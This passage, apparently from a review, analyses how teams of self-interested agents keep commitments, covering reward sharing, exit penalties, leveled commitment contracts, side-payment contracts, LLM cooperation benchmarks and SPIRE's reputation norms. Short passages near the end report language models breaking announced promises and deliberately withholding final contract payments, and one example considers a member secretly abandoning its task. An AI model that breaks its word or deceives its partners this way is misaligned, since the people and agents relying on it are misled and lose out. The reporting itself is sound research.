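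Completely selfish agents did worst. Agents that cared only about the population's average reward earned about 230 each per episode, while agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the population's earned about 306. The difference came from how they divided the work. The agents that cared only about the average typically settled on four cleaners and two pickers, which was more cleaning than the orchard needed. The slightly self-interested agents settled on two cleaners and four pickers.

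Loyalty to a smaller group also worked well. Agents with a weight of 0.8 on their team and 0.2 on themselves earned about 299. When the weight on themselves rose to 0.4, they earned about 250, because one agent spent part of its time picking apples instead of cleaning. Complete loyalty to a team of two was among the five best credos, so sharing everything failed only when all six agents did it together.

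*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern for agents that shared rewards fully within their teams. Agents earned more in three teams of two or two teams of three than in a single team of six. Rewards were less equal with three pairs than with two teams of three, because one pair tended to pick apples while the other two each supplied a cleaner.

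Six completely loyal agents would have done at least as well as any others if they had learned the behaviour that maximises the average reward, but they failed to learn it. The results therefore do not show that self-interest is better for a group in principle. Radke and colleagues suggest that learning becomes harder as more agents share their rewards, because each agent finds it harder to tell which of its own actions helped.

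Under complete sharing, an agent receives about 0.17 points for every apple, whoever picks it. With a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the population's average reward, it receives about 0.33 points for an apple it picks and 0.13 for one that another agent picks. This difference may be enough to draw surplus cleaners to the orchard.

Other work supports the idea that the reward an agent learns from can differ from the goal by which its designer judges the team. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, searched for individual reward functions that would make a fully cooperative team perform better than if every member learned from the team's reward. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that, under suitable conditions, a team with several conflicting objectives can do better when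 its members have different preferences among them. Both papers use individual rewards or preferences to benefit the team, whereas the private goals in a mixed-motive team may come from somebody else. Moderate concern for the group also did best in Grosz and colleagues' SPIRE simulations.

Learning can also lead agents to cooperate more than their incentives justify. In an experiment in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, 30 agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and gave its partner a benefit. The agents could see which team a partner belonged to, and in a single round they would have gained by defecting against outsiders. With five teams of six, they defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2 but learned to cooperate with them when it was 5. That is a good outcome, but a designer can't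 rely on it, because an agent that reconsidered its choice would find that it could gain more by defecting.

### How much reward must members share?

A designer can set the weights in its own agents, but agents with different owners need a reason to care about one another. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that members sign a binding contract beforehand to give the others a fixed share of their earnings. They measured how severe the dilemma is by the largest share members can keep while cooperation remains each member's best choice, whatever the others do.

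In the worked example, choosing B raises a member's private payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. If each member keeps a share *s* of its payoff and gives the rest to its partner, choosing B gains a member *s* × 1 but reduces what it receives from its partner by (1 − *s*) × 3. A is at least as good as B when *s* is no more than 3/4, so each must hand over at least a quarter. The two members with outside offers worth 14 face the same dilemma, since their payoffs are all 7 higher. They too would keep their tasks if each promised the other slightly more than a quarter of its payoff.

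The necessary share can grow quickly with group size. Suppose defecting still gains a member 1, but the loss of 3 is now spread evenly over the other members. In a group of *n*, each member can then keep at most 3/(*n* + 2) of its earnings, which is 60 per cent with three members, 25 per cent with ten and about 3 per cent with a hundred. The limit falls because each of the others loses so little from one defection that its payments to the defector barely change.

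How much of their reward members can keep while still cooperating depends on who affects whom. If each member's work benefits only one other, and the members form a ring, each can keep 75 per cent however large the group is, and give the rest to the member on whom it depends. If members affect everybody but affect their neighbours most, the share they can keep falls towards 43 per cent as the group grows, but not below it. A central member who deals separately with all the others has to give each of them a reason to cooperate, so the share it can keep falls as fast as in a group where everybody affects everybody equally.

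Willis and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, to find the smallest transfers for an irregular group. In one three-player game with no pattern to its payoffs, members could keep 49 per cent if the program determined who paid whom, but only 36 per cent if everyone shared equally. The number of constraints roughly doubles with each extra member. Solving the program on a laptop took 0.02 seconds with eight members and 86 seconds with seventeen, so the exact method suits only small teams.

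Equal sharing can fail when the team does best if some members don't cooperate. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the players earn the most in total when exactly two cooperate. Equal sharing can make each of the three best outcomes an equilibrium, but it doesn't determine who should defect, so the players may fail to coordinate. If they agree beforehand who will defect, unequal transfers can make the agreed role the best choice for each player, although each keeps only 3/11 of its own earnings. A team that would gain from releasing one member from a commitment, but not two, has the same coordination problem.

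The method maximises the sum of the members' own rewards and has no separate group reward, so it serves the team's goal only if that sum reflects the goal. Members also need a common currency that they value equally and a way to enforce the contract. Some may refuse to sign. For example, when defecting is beneficial only against a cooperator, a member who expects the others to cooperate anyway has no reason to give anything away. The calculation also doesn't ensure that the final division is fair.

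An outside offer that arrives after the members have signed can also make the contract fail. In the two-member example, if the gain from leaving rises from 1 to 2 while the partner's loss stays at 3, each member would have to hand over 40 per cent. A contract for 25 per cent would no longer keep either of them on its task.

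## Why does a member drop a team task for a better offer, and what should leaving cost?

Suppose ten members share all group costs equally. One has a team task that pays 50 and receives an outside offer that pays 120. If it leaves, the task goes undone and the group loses 100. The member bears 10 of that loss, so it gains 120 − 50 − 10 = 60 by leaving. The other nine lose 10 each, or 90 in all, so the team's total falls by 30.

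If all ten members get such an offer and leave, each receives 120 but bears a tenth of the total loss of 1,000. Each ends up with 20, which is 30 less than if everyone had stayed, so the ten face a social dilemma.

With a smaller group cost, the same departure helps the team:

| | Undone task costs the group 100 | Undone task costs the group 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the member who leaves | 60 | 66 |
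| Loss to the other nine | 90 | 36 |
| Change in the team's total | −30 | +30 |
| Change for each member if all ten leave | −30 | +30 |

A ban on leaving would stop both departures, including the useful one, but a charge can stop only the harmful one. Suppose a member who leaves must pay the other nine exactly what they lose. In the first case it would pay 90 and end up 30 worse off, so it stays. In the second case it pays 36 and still gains 30, and the others lose nothing. In general, a member that already bears *c*/*n* of the group cost *c* should pay the others *c* − *c*/*n*. It then leaves only when its gain exceeds the whole cost.

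Grosz and colleagues blamed much of the free-riding in their SPIRE simulations on the imbalance in this example, where members split the group costs while the leaver kept all the extra income. But they doubted that charging the leaver the whole cost would be wise, because they expected it to stop nearly all departures, which would raise the group's income from its tasks but significantly lower individual incomes. They did not test this, and in the example a full charge stops only the harmful departures. This difference may arise partly because SPIRE's norms already cut a leaver's future income, so a full charge would be a second penalty, and replacements may also matter.

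### When another member can take over

In SPIRE, an idle member who can do a dropped task takes it over and receives its pay. The group still bears a cost for finding the replacement, but a smaller one than if the task went undone. Suppose this cost is 20 in the example. The member who leaves gains 68, the replacement gains 48, and the other eight lose 16 between them. The group as a whole gains 100, whereas it lost 30 without a replacement.

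A full charge is now too high, because the leaver ignores what the replacement earns. With an outside offer of 60, a handover would raise the total by 40. But a member charged the full cost of 20 would stay, because the offer pays only 10 more than the team task. The full charge is right again if the replacement has to give up other work that is also worth 50, since the handover then brings it no extra income.

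Whether a replacement is available depends on what everyone else is doing. Under one of the norms that Grosz and colleagues tested, nobody could step in for about 5 per cent of outside offers when five-sixths of the team was working at any time. When every member was working, no replacement was ever available. As the number of offers rose from 10 to 75 per cent of the number of tasks, the share without a replacement rose from almost nothing to 48 per cent. Average individual income rose with the first few extra offers but fell once there were many, because the costs of undone tasks exceeded the income from outside. Idle members fill in for the first to leave, which leaves fewer replacements for those who leave later, so a flat charge that suits the first departure may be much too low for later ones.

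### Agreeing on a penalty in advance

Contracts between self-interested programs were traditionally binding, however much circumstances changed. Sandholm and Lesser introduced a more flexible kind in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* and analysed it in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). A leveled commitment contract lets either side leave at any time by paying the other a penalty set in the contract. The size of the penalties determines the level of commitment, from none when they are zero to almost binding when they are high.

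In their model, a client hires a worker to do a task. The contract states what each must do, the price *P* the client will pay, and the penalty for leaving, which is *a* for the client and *b* for the worker. After signing, each side learns its best outside offer. For the client, that is the lowest price at which somebody else would do the task, and for the worker, it is the highest pay available elsewhere. Each side knows its own offer but only the probabilities of the other's possible offers. If either leaves, the client no longer owes the price and the worker no longer owes the work.

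The parties could instead list the events that would release them. Sandholm and Lesser give three objections: the parties may not foresee every event, the list can grow explosively if it must cover combinations of events, and a party that alone observes an event may lie about it. The last objection applies to a team member with an outside offer, because the others may be unable to check whether the offer is real. With a fixed penalty they don't need to check, since a member that invents an offer in order to leave must still pay.

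If each side considered only its own offer, the decision rules would be simple:

- The worker leaves if its outside pay is above *P* + *b*.
- The client leaves if its outside price is below *P* − *a*.

A self-interested party also has to consider that the other might leave first. It would then be free to take its own outside offer, and it would receive a penalty instead of paying one. Suppose that the worker must decide first, and that the client will leave with probability *q* if the worker stays. The worker compares its outside pay minus *b* with what it can expect from staying. It leaves only if its outside pay is above

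*P* + (*b* + *qa*)/(1 − *q*).

In Sandholm and Lesser's example, the client's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the worker's outside pay anything from 0 to 110. The contract sets a price of 52.5 and leaving penalties of 30 for the client and 20 for the worker. The client leaves if it finds a price below 22.5, so *q* is 0.225. The worker would leave for any offer above 72.5 under the simple rule, but only for one above 87 under the strategic rule.

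For example, a worker with an offer of 80 could leave and keep 60 after the penalty. If it stays, it has a 22.5 per cent chance of receiving 110 (the outside pay plus the client's penalty) and otherwise gets 52.5. Staying is therefore worth about 65 on average, so the worker stays. But the combined expected payoff for worker and client is lower if the worker stays, at about 15, than if it leaves, at 30.

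### Why an exit can be better than a binding promise

The leveled contract in this example still benefits both sides, although no binding contract could. Without a contract, the client expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the worker expects to earn 55, so no fixed price suits both. Under the leveled contract, the client's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the worker's expected income rises to about 61.7. The gains come from outside offers good enough to justify paying the penalty.

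Sandholm and Lesser also proved that a leveled contract can often improve on a binding one that both sides would accept. In their proof, they let only the client leave and set its penalty so that the worker does equally well on average whether the client leaves or stays.

Suppose that the client's outside price is again uniform between 0 and 100, that the worker expects to earn 40 elsewhere, and that the two have a binding contract at 45. They could raise the price to 49 and let the client leave for a penalty of 9. The worker then gets 49 if the client stays, and an average of 40 + 9 = 49 if it leaves. The client leaves when it finds a price below 40, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and it then pays an average of 29, including the penalty. Its expected cost is therefore 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 29 = 41. Each side is 4 better off than under the binding contract.

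This works if the client has some chance of finding a price below what the worker expects to earn elsewhere, or if the worker might find pay above what the client expects to pay elsewhere. The construction also requires a limit on how good outside offers can be, so that a high enough penalty can keep one side from leaving.

The exit procedure affects how reluctant each side is to leave. For the same penalties, a worker is most reluctant if it must decide first, less reluctant if both sides decide at once and both pay when both leave, and least reluctant if they decide at once and neither pays when both leave. Sandholm and Lesser report a later result that all three procedures produce the same total for parties that care only about expected income, provided the price and penalties are optimal for each procedure. They see practical advantages in letting one side decide first, because the outcome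 is then always unique. If no trusted third party is available to run a simultaneous decision, each side can send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other side's encrypted decision.

Exit rights do not help when leaving hurts the other side more than it benefits the leaver. In one variant of the model, the worker must turn down its outside offer before the client knows whether it will leave. If the worker then has no other income, a client that leaves pays someone else for the task while the worker sits idle. In that case, no leveled contract improves on a binding one. A member that gives up other work to join a team can be in the same position.

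### Choosing a penalty for a team member

The incentive to wait is weaker in many teams, because one member's departure does not release the rest from their tasks. It returns when the whole project ends as soon as anybody leaves. For a simpler case, suppose that a single member has a task worth 50, that its outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that leaving harms the rest of the team by 30. With a penalty *F*, the member leaves for any offer above 50 + *F*. The penalty only moves money within the team, so the joint change from a departure is the offer minus 80. Averaging over all offers gives an expected joint change of

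2 − (*F* − 30)²/200,

for any penalty between 0 and 50.

| Penalty | Chance that the member leaves | Expected joint change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −2.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 0 |
| 30 | 20% | +2 |
| 40 | 10% | +1.5 |
| 50 or more | 0% | 0 |

With no penalty, the member takes offers between 50 and 80, which are worth less than the harm they cause. A penalty high enough to act as a ban prevents this harm but also gives up the offers above 80. The best penalty equals the harm, but any penalty between 10 and 50 does better than a ban. The team therefore doesn't need an exact estimate of the harm. If its estimate is off by 10 in either direction, it still gets three-quarters of the possible gain.

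Grosz and colleagues thought that a balanced policy would require information about outside offers that a designer may not have. But when the member makes a single decision and the team has no replacement, the best penalty depends only on the harm that leaving causes. The range of offers affects how often the member leaves and how much the team gains, but not the offer at which leaving becomes worthwhile.

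A penalty of 30 leaves the departing member with the whole gain, because it only compensates the others for the harm to them. If the others set the penalty to maximise their own income, they would choose 40. They would then gain 1 on average and the member 0.5, so the total gain would fall from 2 to 1.5. It is better to keep the penalty at 30 and have the member pay the others 1 when it joins, so that each side gains 1. Sandholm and Lesser likewise recommend bargaining over the contract price and then fitting the penalties to it. If the parties fix the penalties first, some ways of dividing the gain reduce it.

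The harm may also change over time. A backup dropped on Monday is easier to reassign than one dropped an hour before the deadline. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that increase with time for another reason. When agents have many contracts with one another, one departure can make another worthwhile, and agents may keep leaving and rejoining the same deals. Rising penalties discourage this. A penalty can also depend on the member's record, as under SPIRE's norms.

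### Penalties can keep members from joining

All this assumes that the member has already joined. In *Investigating Commitment Flexibility in Multi-Agent Contracts*, Teague and Sonenberg studied agents that also decide whether to commit. Grosz and colleagues describe a set-up in which agents receive two rounds of task offers, some of which require collaboration, and may drop a task accepted in the first round for a more valuable one in the second. Teague and Sonenberg compared penalties for leaving with an internal measure of social consciousness, which represents an agent's sense of being a responsible partner.

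Both made agents less likely to drop their tasks. But groups generally did worse under the penalties, because agents that expected a better offer in the second round could avoid the penalty by refusing to collaborate in the first. A low rate of dropped tasks can therefore be misleading, because the agents most likely to leave may never have joined.

The same thing can happen in the example with the best penalty. Suppose the member can stay independent and do a small job worth 40, which it may drop without penalty when its outside offer arrives. Staying independent is worth 58 on average. Joining the team is worth 62.5 with no penalty but only 52 with a penalty of 30, so the penalty stops the member from joining. The results below assume that the team loses 30 whenever nobody does the task.

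| | Member's expected income | Effect on the rest of the team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins with no penalty | 62.5 | −15 | 47.5 |
| Joins with a penalty of 30 | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Does not join | 58 | −30 | 28 |

The penalty of 30 is best once a member has joined, but introducing it would reduce the total from 47.5 to 28, because the member would not join. The team could solve this by paying the member slightly more than 6 to join, and would still gain, since losing the member costs it 30.

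This may explain why penalties made new deals possible in Sandholm and Lesser's work but discouraged collaboration in Teague and Sonenberg's. If the parties can adjust the price, it can compensate a member for the risk of paying a penalty, whereas a penalty added to fixed pay only makes joining less attractive. Teague and Sonenberg also proposed an approach that needs no penalty, in which agents choose partners based on estimates of their reliability.

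### Side payments between learning agents

Exit penalties apply only when an agent leaves a contract, but contracts can also reward or penalize what agents do while they remain in it. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested such contracts in *Get It in Writing*, using selfish agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents based on their actions and the state of the world. The rule takes effect only if all the others accept. Agents can still act as they like, but the transfers change how much reward they receive.

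The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The proposed contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both now lose 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still loses 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, since a player loses 1 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator and 1.5 instead of 2 against a defector. Selfish players accept the contract because each expects to lose 1 with it and 2 without it.

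The timing of the agreement matters. In an alternative called gifting, agents may give away reward at any time but make no commitment beforehand. A selfish agent has no reason to make the gift after its partner has cooperated, so gifting leaves the game's equilibria unchanged.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that contracts can achieve the highest possible total reward in any game where agents observe everything, if the range of available contracts is wide enough. The agent proposing the contract must leave every other agent at least as well off as it would be without one, but can keep the rest of the total reward, so it gains most when that total is highest. It can secure the highest total with a contract that punishes every departure from the best joint plan.

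The proof also shows how unfair the result can be, because the proposer takes the whole gain and the others are no better off than before. Letting more agents propose is a risky remedy, because an agent might then waste effort improving its position in case it rejects a later proposal, which could lower the total. Limiting transfers could make the division fairer, but it might also lower the total.

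The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games, with five training runs for each setting. In each game they chose by hand what the contract could reward or punish, and the agents chose the amount:

- In an enlarged prisoner's dilemma, defectors paid the other agents.
- In a public-goods game, agents paid for each unit they failed to invest.
- In Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more are nearby, agents paid up to 10 for picking an apple in a sparse area.
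- In Cleanup, the river-and-orchard game, the others paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed.
- In a traffic game, an ambulance that lost 100 for every step of delay could pay cars to stay behind it, while the cars lost only 1 per step.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward at all three group sizes. Agents that trained selfishly without contracts, and agents that could give gifts, settled on poor outcomes. Contracts also worked well in the traffic game, where cooperation without payment would leave the cars worse off.

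The public-goods game shows why larger groups need larger payments. Every unit invested produces 1.2 units, which all *n* agents share equally, so the investor recovers only 1.2/*n* of it. To make investing worthwhile, an agent must have to pay more than 1 − 1.2/*n* for each unit it withholds, which is 0.4 for two agents and 0.85 for eight. The contracts allowed payments of up to 1.2, which is enough for every group size.

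Learning which contract to propose was harder in complex games. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training did poorly, perhaps because a proposer judges contracts badly before the others have learned how to respond to them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, then learn what to propose and accept. In Harvest, Cleanup and the traffic game, this method did at least as well as a central controller that trained all the agents together, except in Harvest with two agents, where selfish training without contracts did best because there was so much space that the agents hardly affected each other.

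These results show that selfish agents can learn to use a well-chosen contract, but the researchers had already identified which behaviour to reward. In a mixed-motive team, someone would have to work that out for each kind of task. Willis and colleagues point out that contracts over actions are burdensome to write if they must cover every combination of actions in every situation. This is one reason their own method transfers only a share of each agent's reward.

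### Contracts between language-model agents

Language models can read and write contracts without special training for each game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this ability to compare four ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four social dilemmas. Players could meet the same partner repeatedly, meet new partners whose past behaviour they could see, hand their decision to a mediator, or agree on payments that depended on their actions. Without any of these four supports, the models consistently defected in single-round games, regardless of size and with or without extended reasoning.

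Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among capable models. Cooperation based on repeated interaction fell sharply when partners changed. In simulated populations, letting strategies with higher individual payoffs spread raised cooperation under the four mechanisms. The models usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest, so the results do not depend on the models being generous.

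In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so any payment above 1 from a defector to a cooperator makes cooperating the better choice. In their trust game, only the second player needs a penalty. If the first player invests, the second can either split the return, giving each 10, or take 20 and leave the first with nothing. A penalty above 10 for taking everything makes splitting the better choice, so the first player can invest safely.

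Writing a good contract about an uncertain future is a harder test for models. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) introduced ContractSim, in which two agents negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over several turns. The paper translated each contract into limits on the agents' actions to calculate how well each side would fare if it obeyed the contract but otherwise pursued its own interests.

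When chance played little part, the models wrote contracts that they could fulfil and that benefited both sides. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models did so, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better than the models. This is a serious weakness for teams whose members may get outside offers, because uncertainty about the future is the main reason to include a right to leave.

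Wyse and colleagues also let agents write their own contracts, ranging from ordinary language to formal terms. Their agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, and the researchers studied whether contracts could improve the results. A computer can run a contract written as code to settle what each side owes, whereas a contract in ordinary language can deal with exceptions more easily but may need somebody to interpret it.

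### Seeing the breach and collecting the money

Any contract that relies on payments works only if others can see a breach. In Sandholm and Lesser's model they can, because a party that leaves announces it. Christoffersen and colleagues' general proof assumes that agents observe all actions, but they also show that a simpler contract is enough if the resulting state always reveals who deviated. In Cleanup, for example, a contract can depend on how many pieces of waste each agent removes.

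A penalty for leaving a task openly can make it more attractive to abandon the task secretly. Suppose that a member has a task worth 50 and an offer worth 75, and would have to pay 30 to leave. Leaving openly would make it 5 worse off than staying. But if it can take the offer while pretending to do the task, it may collect 125 and avoid the penalty. The team would have been better off with a lower penalty and an honest announcement, because it could then have looked for a replacement. Contracts based on output can help when the team can't observe effort, but they have their own problems.

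Somebody must also make the member pay the penalty. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem by building the transfer into the agents' rewards, so an agent in their model cannot break a contract. Tewolde and colleagues likewise build the payments into the game. A real member could take the outside income and refuse to pay, or have no money to pay with. A platform that handles the team's payments could deduct the penalty from unpaid wages or hold a deposit. A deposit makes payment more certain, but it gives members another reason not to join. If neither is possible, the team can still give an unreliable member worse tasks or lower pay in future, as long as the member wants to keep working with it.

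## Do norms with penalties and rewards keep members to their tasks?

Grosz and colleagues tested two norms in SPIRE (SharedPlans Intention Reconciliation Experiments). One gives unreliable members worse tasks in later weeks, and the other lowers their pay. They call such norms social-commitment policies, meaning rules known to every member that reward keeping team commitments and penalize dropping them. In early tests, a norm of this kind sharply reduced the number of dropped tasks. But neither norm eliminated free-riding, since members who were slightly less responsible than the rest earned slightly more.

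### A week in SPIRE

SPIRE models a team that does the same set of tasks every week, such as a systems administration group's backups, upgrades and printer maintenance. Each task takes one member one time slot and pays between 5 and 100. A central scheduler assigns the tasks at the start of the week. The program then picks members at random and makes them outside offers. Each offer clashes with one of the member's tasks and pays between 100 and 195. If a member accepts, an idle member takes over the dropped task if possible, and all members share the group cost equally.

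In the main experiments, published in 2002, a team of 60 had 2,000 tasks and 600 outside offers a week, so each member had about 33 tasks and received about ten offers. Each run lasted 52 weeks. Grosz and colleagues ignored the first ten weeks, in which members built up a record, and averaged the results of 30 runs.

An earlier version had 12 members, and Sullivan and colleagues published its formula for the group cost. With a replacement, the cost is 12/11 of the highest task value, or about 109. Without one, it rises by four times the value of the dropped task. Suppose a member leaves a task worth 50 for an offer worth 145:

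| | Idle member takes over | Task goes undone |
|---|---|---|
| Group cost | 109 | 309 |
| Leaver's gain after its share of the cost | 86 | 69 |
| Change in the team's total | +36 | −214 |

A member that leaves a task for an outside offer gains nearly as much when leaving does serious harm as when it does none, because it bears only a twelfth of the cost. With no norm, members accepted over 90 per cent of outside offers. The team's income from its tasks, after group costs, was about −2.7 times what it would have earned if nobody had left. Average individual income was also negative, even including outside pay. Once the scheduler assigned at least ten tasks per member according to past behaviour, members earned slightly more than if they had all done every task.

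### How a member weighs an offer

A member compares its current and expected future income if it stays with its task or leaves for an offer. Its current income is the task's pay if it stays, or the offer's pay minus its share of the group cost if it leaves. To calculate future income, it estimates what its tasks will pay next week under each choice and multiplies each estimate by *δ*/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* sets how much the future counts. The multiplier is about 0.67 when *δ* is 0.4, about 5.7 when *δ* is 0.85, and 19 when *δ* is 0.95.

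For example, a member has a task worth 50 and an offer worth 125. If it leaves the task for the offer, its share of the group cost is 5, so its immediate gain is 70. It expects the tasks that depend on its record to pay 700 next week if it stays and 640 if it leaves. With a *δ* of 0.4, the future loss counts as 40, so leaving is better by 30. With a *δ* of 0.6, the future loss counts as 90, so the member stays.

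Some members also have "brownie points", a private measure of how responsible a collaborator each has been. Nobody else sees the points, and they do not affect a member's pay or tasks. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, give the formula. A member that has *B* points, a task worth *T* and an offer worth *O* ends up with

*B* + *O*/*T* points if it stays, and *B* − *T*²/*O* if it leaves.

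The member therefore earns more points for turning down a better offer and loses more for dropping a more valuable task. To weigh points against money, it divides its two possible income totals by the larger one, does the same with its two possible point totals, and takes a weighted average of the results.

If the member in the example starts with 200 points, it will have 202.5 after staying or 180 after leaving. Staying scores about 0.95 for income and 1 for points, while leaving scores 1 for income and 0.89 for points. The member leaves if points have a weight of 0.1 but stays if the weight is above about 0.33.

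Because only the proportional change in points counts, a long record of loyalty makes leaving easier. If the same member had 2,000 points, it would lose only about 1 per cent of them by leaving, and it would leave unless points had a weight above 0.83.

### Worse tasks or lower pay

The first norm ranks members by a score that starts at 0. At the end of each week the score becomes

0.5 × old score − *d* − 5*D*,

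where *d* is the number of tasks that the member dropped and somebody else took over, and *D* is the number that went undone. The member with the highest score gets the ten most valuable tasks it can do, the next member gets the next ten, and so on. The scheduler hands out the remaining tasks, about 70 per cent of the total, at random.

Under the second norm, the scheduler assigns all tasks at random but pays less for ten of each member's tasks if its record is poor. The score now counts upwards. It halves each week as before, then rises by 1 for each dropped task that somebody took over and by 1.1 for each that went undone. A member with score *x* receives the fraction

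1.04/(1 + *e*^((*x* − 5)/1.5))

of the normal pay for those ten tasks. SPIRE then multiplies this by a second factor, usually between 0.8 and 1, that falls as the whole group's record worsens. Grosz and colleagues compare it to a company with a bad reputation that has to bid lower for its next job.

The table follows one member for three weeks, leaving out the group factor.

| Week | Tasks dropped | Ranking score | Discount score | Share of pay kept |
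|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two taken over, one undone | −7 | 3.1 | 81% |
| 2 | None | −3.5 | 1.55 | 95% |
| 3 | One taken over | −2.75 | 1.775 | 93% |

A member with a ranking score of −7 still gets the best tasks if everybody else scored worse. Members cannot see one another's scores, so each guesses from its own change of position how many others dropped tasks, then estimates what it would lose by dropping one itself. Sometimes it estimates that it would lose nothing. Grosz and colleagues replaced those zero estimates with 20, the average loss they had measured in such cases. Under discounting, a member can calculate its loss much more accurately. Discounting also works on a member when no other member can do a valuable task, whereas under ranking that member would get the task at full pay whatever its record.

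However, under the discount, a member with a very bad record has little more to lose by dropping another task. One more dropped task costs a member with a score of 5 about 17 per cent of normal pay, but it costs a member with a score of 9 only about 3 per cent, roughly the same as a member with a clean record. Das and colleagues used a straight-line penalty in their simpler model partly to avoid "dropouts", members that give up on their reputation and take every offer.

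### Which norm did better

Grosz and colleagues first gave all 60 members the same settings and looked for those that produced the highest average individual income. Under ranking, the best settings were a *δ* of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1 on brownie points. Under discounting, they were a *δ* of 0.85 and no brownie points. Members with lower values left so often that group costs outweighed the extra income, while those with higher values turned down too many good offers.

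The researchers had expected a moderate weight on brownie points to help under both norms. They suspect it did not help under discounting because members could already predict their losses well. The higher *δ* has a simpler explanation. Under both norms, the team loses income through group costs and undone tasks, but under discounting it also loses the pay that SPIRE withholds, so members do better if they leave less often. Under ranking, any good task that an unreliable member loses goes to somebody else.

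Grosz and colleagues also predicted that discounting would be better for both the group and its members, but the results supported this only for the group. Members dropped fewer tasks under discounting, and the group earned more from its tasks, but average individual income, which includes outside offers, tended to be somewhat higher under ranking. The comparison is a little unfair to discounting, because SPIRE discards the withheld pay, which a real team could share out. The group-reputation factor also lowers pay only under discounting, although it represents the team's customers and is not part of the norm.

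The evidence for brownie points is mixed as well. In an earlier experiment with 12 members and the ranking norm, Glass and Grosz expected total income to be highest when members gave the points a weight close to 1. It peaked at a weight of 0.3, although the results for nearby weights were within the margin of error. Members with very strong consciences had turned down offers worth more than the harm their leaving would have caused. Income from team tasks alone kept rising with the weight. When the team had fewer tasks, total income was roughly the same over a wide range of weights and seemed highest with no brownie points. Brownie points therefore get the team's work done more reliably than they raise total income.

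A designer can write brownie points into a simple program, but a language model's attitude to promises comes from its training. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), leading models publicly announced an action and then chose what to do. They broke their word in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. In games with two possible actions, they took more than 70 per cent of the chances to gain by breaking it. Their written reasoning usually showed no awareness that they were breaking a promise. A team of such models could not rely on conscience alone to keep members to their tasks.

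### Busier teams and more offers

The researchers next varied the workload, from a third of the members working in each time slot to all of them, while keeping the percentage of tasks the norm affected constant. They expected that busier teams would have fewer replacements, so members would leave less often and both individual and group income would fall.

Members did leave less often when the team was busier, because more tasks then depended on their records and they had more to lose. The availability of replacements didn't affect this at first, since under ranking one could always be found until more than two-thirds of the team was busy. Individual income fell as expected, mainly because members turned down more offers. Contrary to the prediction, the group's income from tasks rose until five-sixths of the members were busy and fell only when all of them were. The results under discounting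 followed the same pattern.

Sullivan and colleagues had found the opposite effect on departures in their 12-member version, where members left more often as the workload rose, until everybody was busy. Their scheduler always assigned ten tasks per member by rank, starting with the most valuable tasks. With more tasks to choose from, it could assign tasks of similar value, so a good rank was worth less. A ranking norm therefore does little to keep members to their tasks when those tasks are nearly equal in value.

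Under both norms, members accepted a smaller share of offers as offers became more frequent. This contradicted another prediction, that the share would stay the same. Under ranking, the share fell because replacements ran out, which raised the cost of leaving. Under discounting, it fell mainly because the penalty depends on how many tasks a member drops, so accepting the same share of more offers would have ruined the member's record.

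Discounting worked better than ranking when there were more offers. When there were three offers for every four tasks, no replacement was available for 5.6 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent under ranking. Average individual income rose slightly over the whole range, without the fall that occurred under ranking. Grosz and colleagues attribute these results to the more accurate estimates members can make under discounting.

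### When members know the end date

Penalties that work through future income weaken as the future gets shorter. With a *δ* of 0.8, next week's loss has a weight of 4 if the collaboration has no known end, about 2 with three weeks left, 0.8 with one week left, and 0 in the final week.

Glass and Grosz compared teams that knew they would work together for 52 weeks with teams that did not know when they would stop. Both kinds of team behaved alike at first. From about week 41, members who knew the end date dropped more and more tasks, and in the last week they dropped nearly three times as many as members who did not know it. Glass and Grosz concluded that designers should keep agents from knowing exactly how long they will work together.

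Language models behaved similarly in the catering negotiations of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. GPT-5.6-Sol earned the most as a customer but was the first to break the contract in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything and had nothing left to withhold in return. An automated analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate.

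### Free-riding in mixed teams

In all these experiments, the members of a team had identical settings. Grosz and colleagues then mixed slightly less responsible members with members that had the best settings. Under ranking, the less responsible members had no brownie points in one experiment and a *δ* of 0.3 instead of 0.4 in another. Under discounting, they had a *δ* of 0.75 instead of 0.85.

In all three experiments, the less responsible members earned slightly more than their teammates. But a team of only less responsible members earned less per member than a team of responsible ones, and both kinds of member earned more as the share of responsible members grew. The less responsible members benefited because their teammates kept group costs down for everyone by staying with their tasks.

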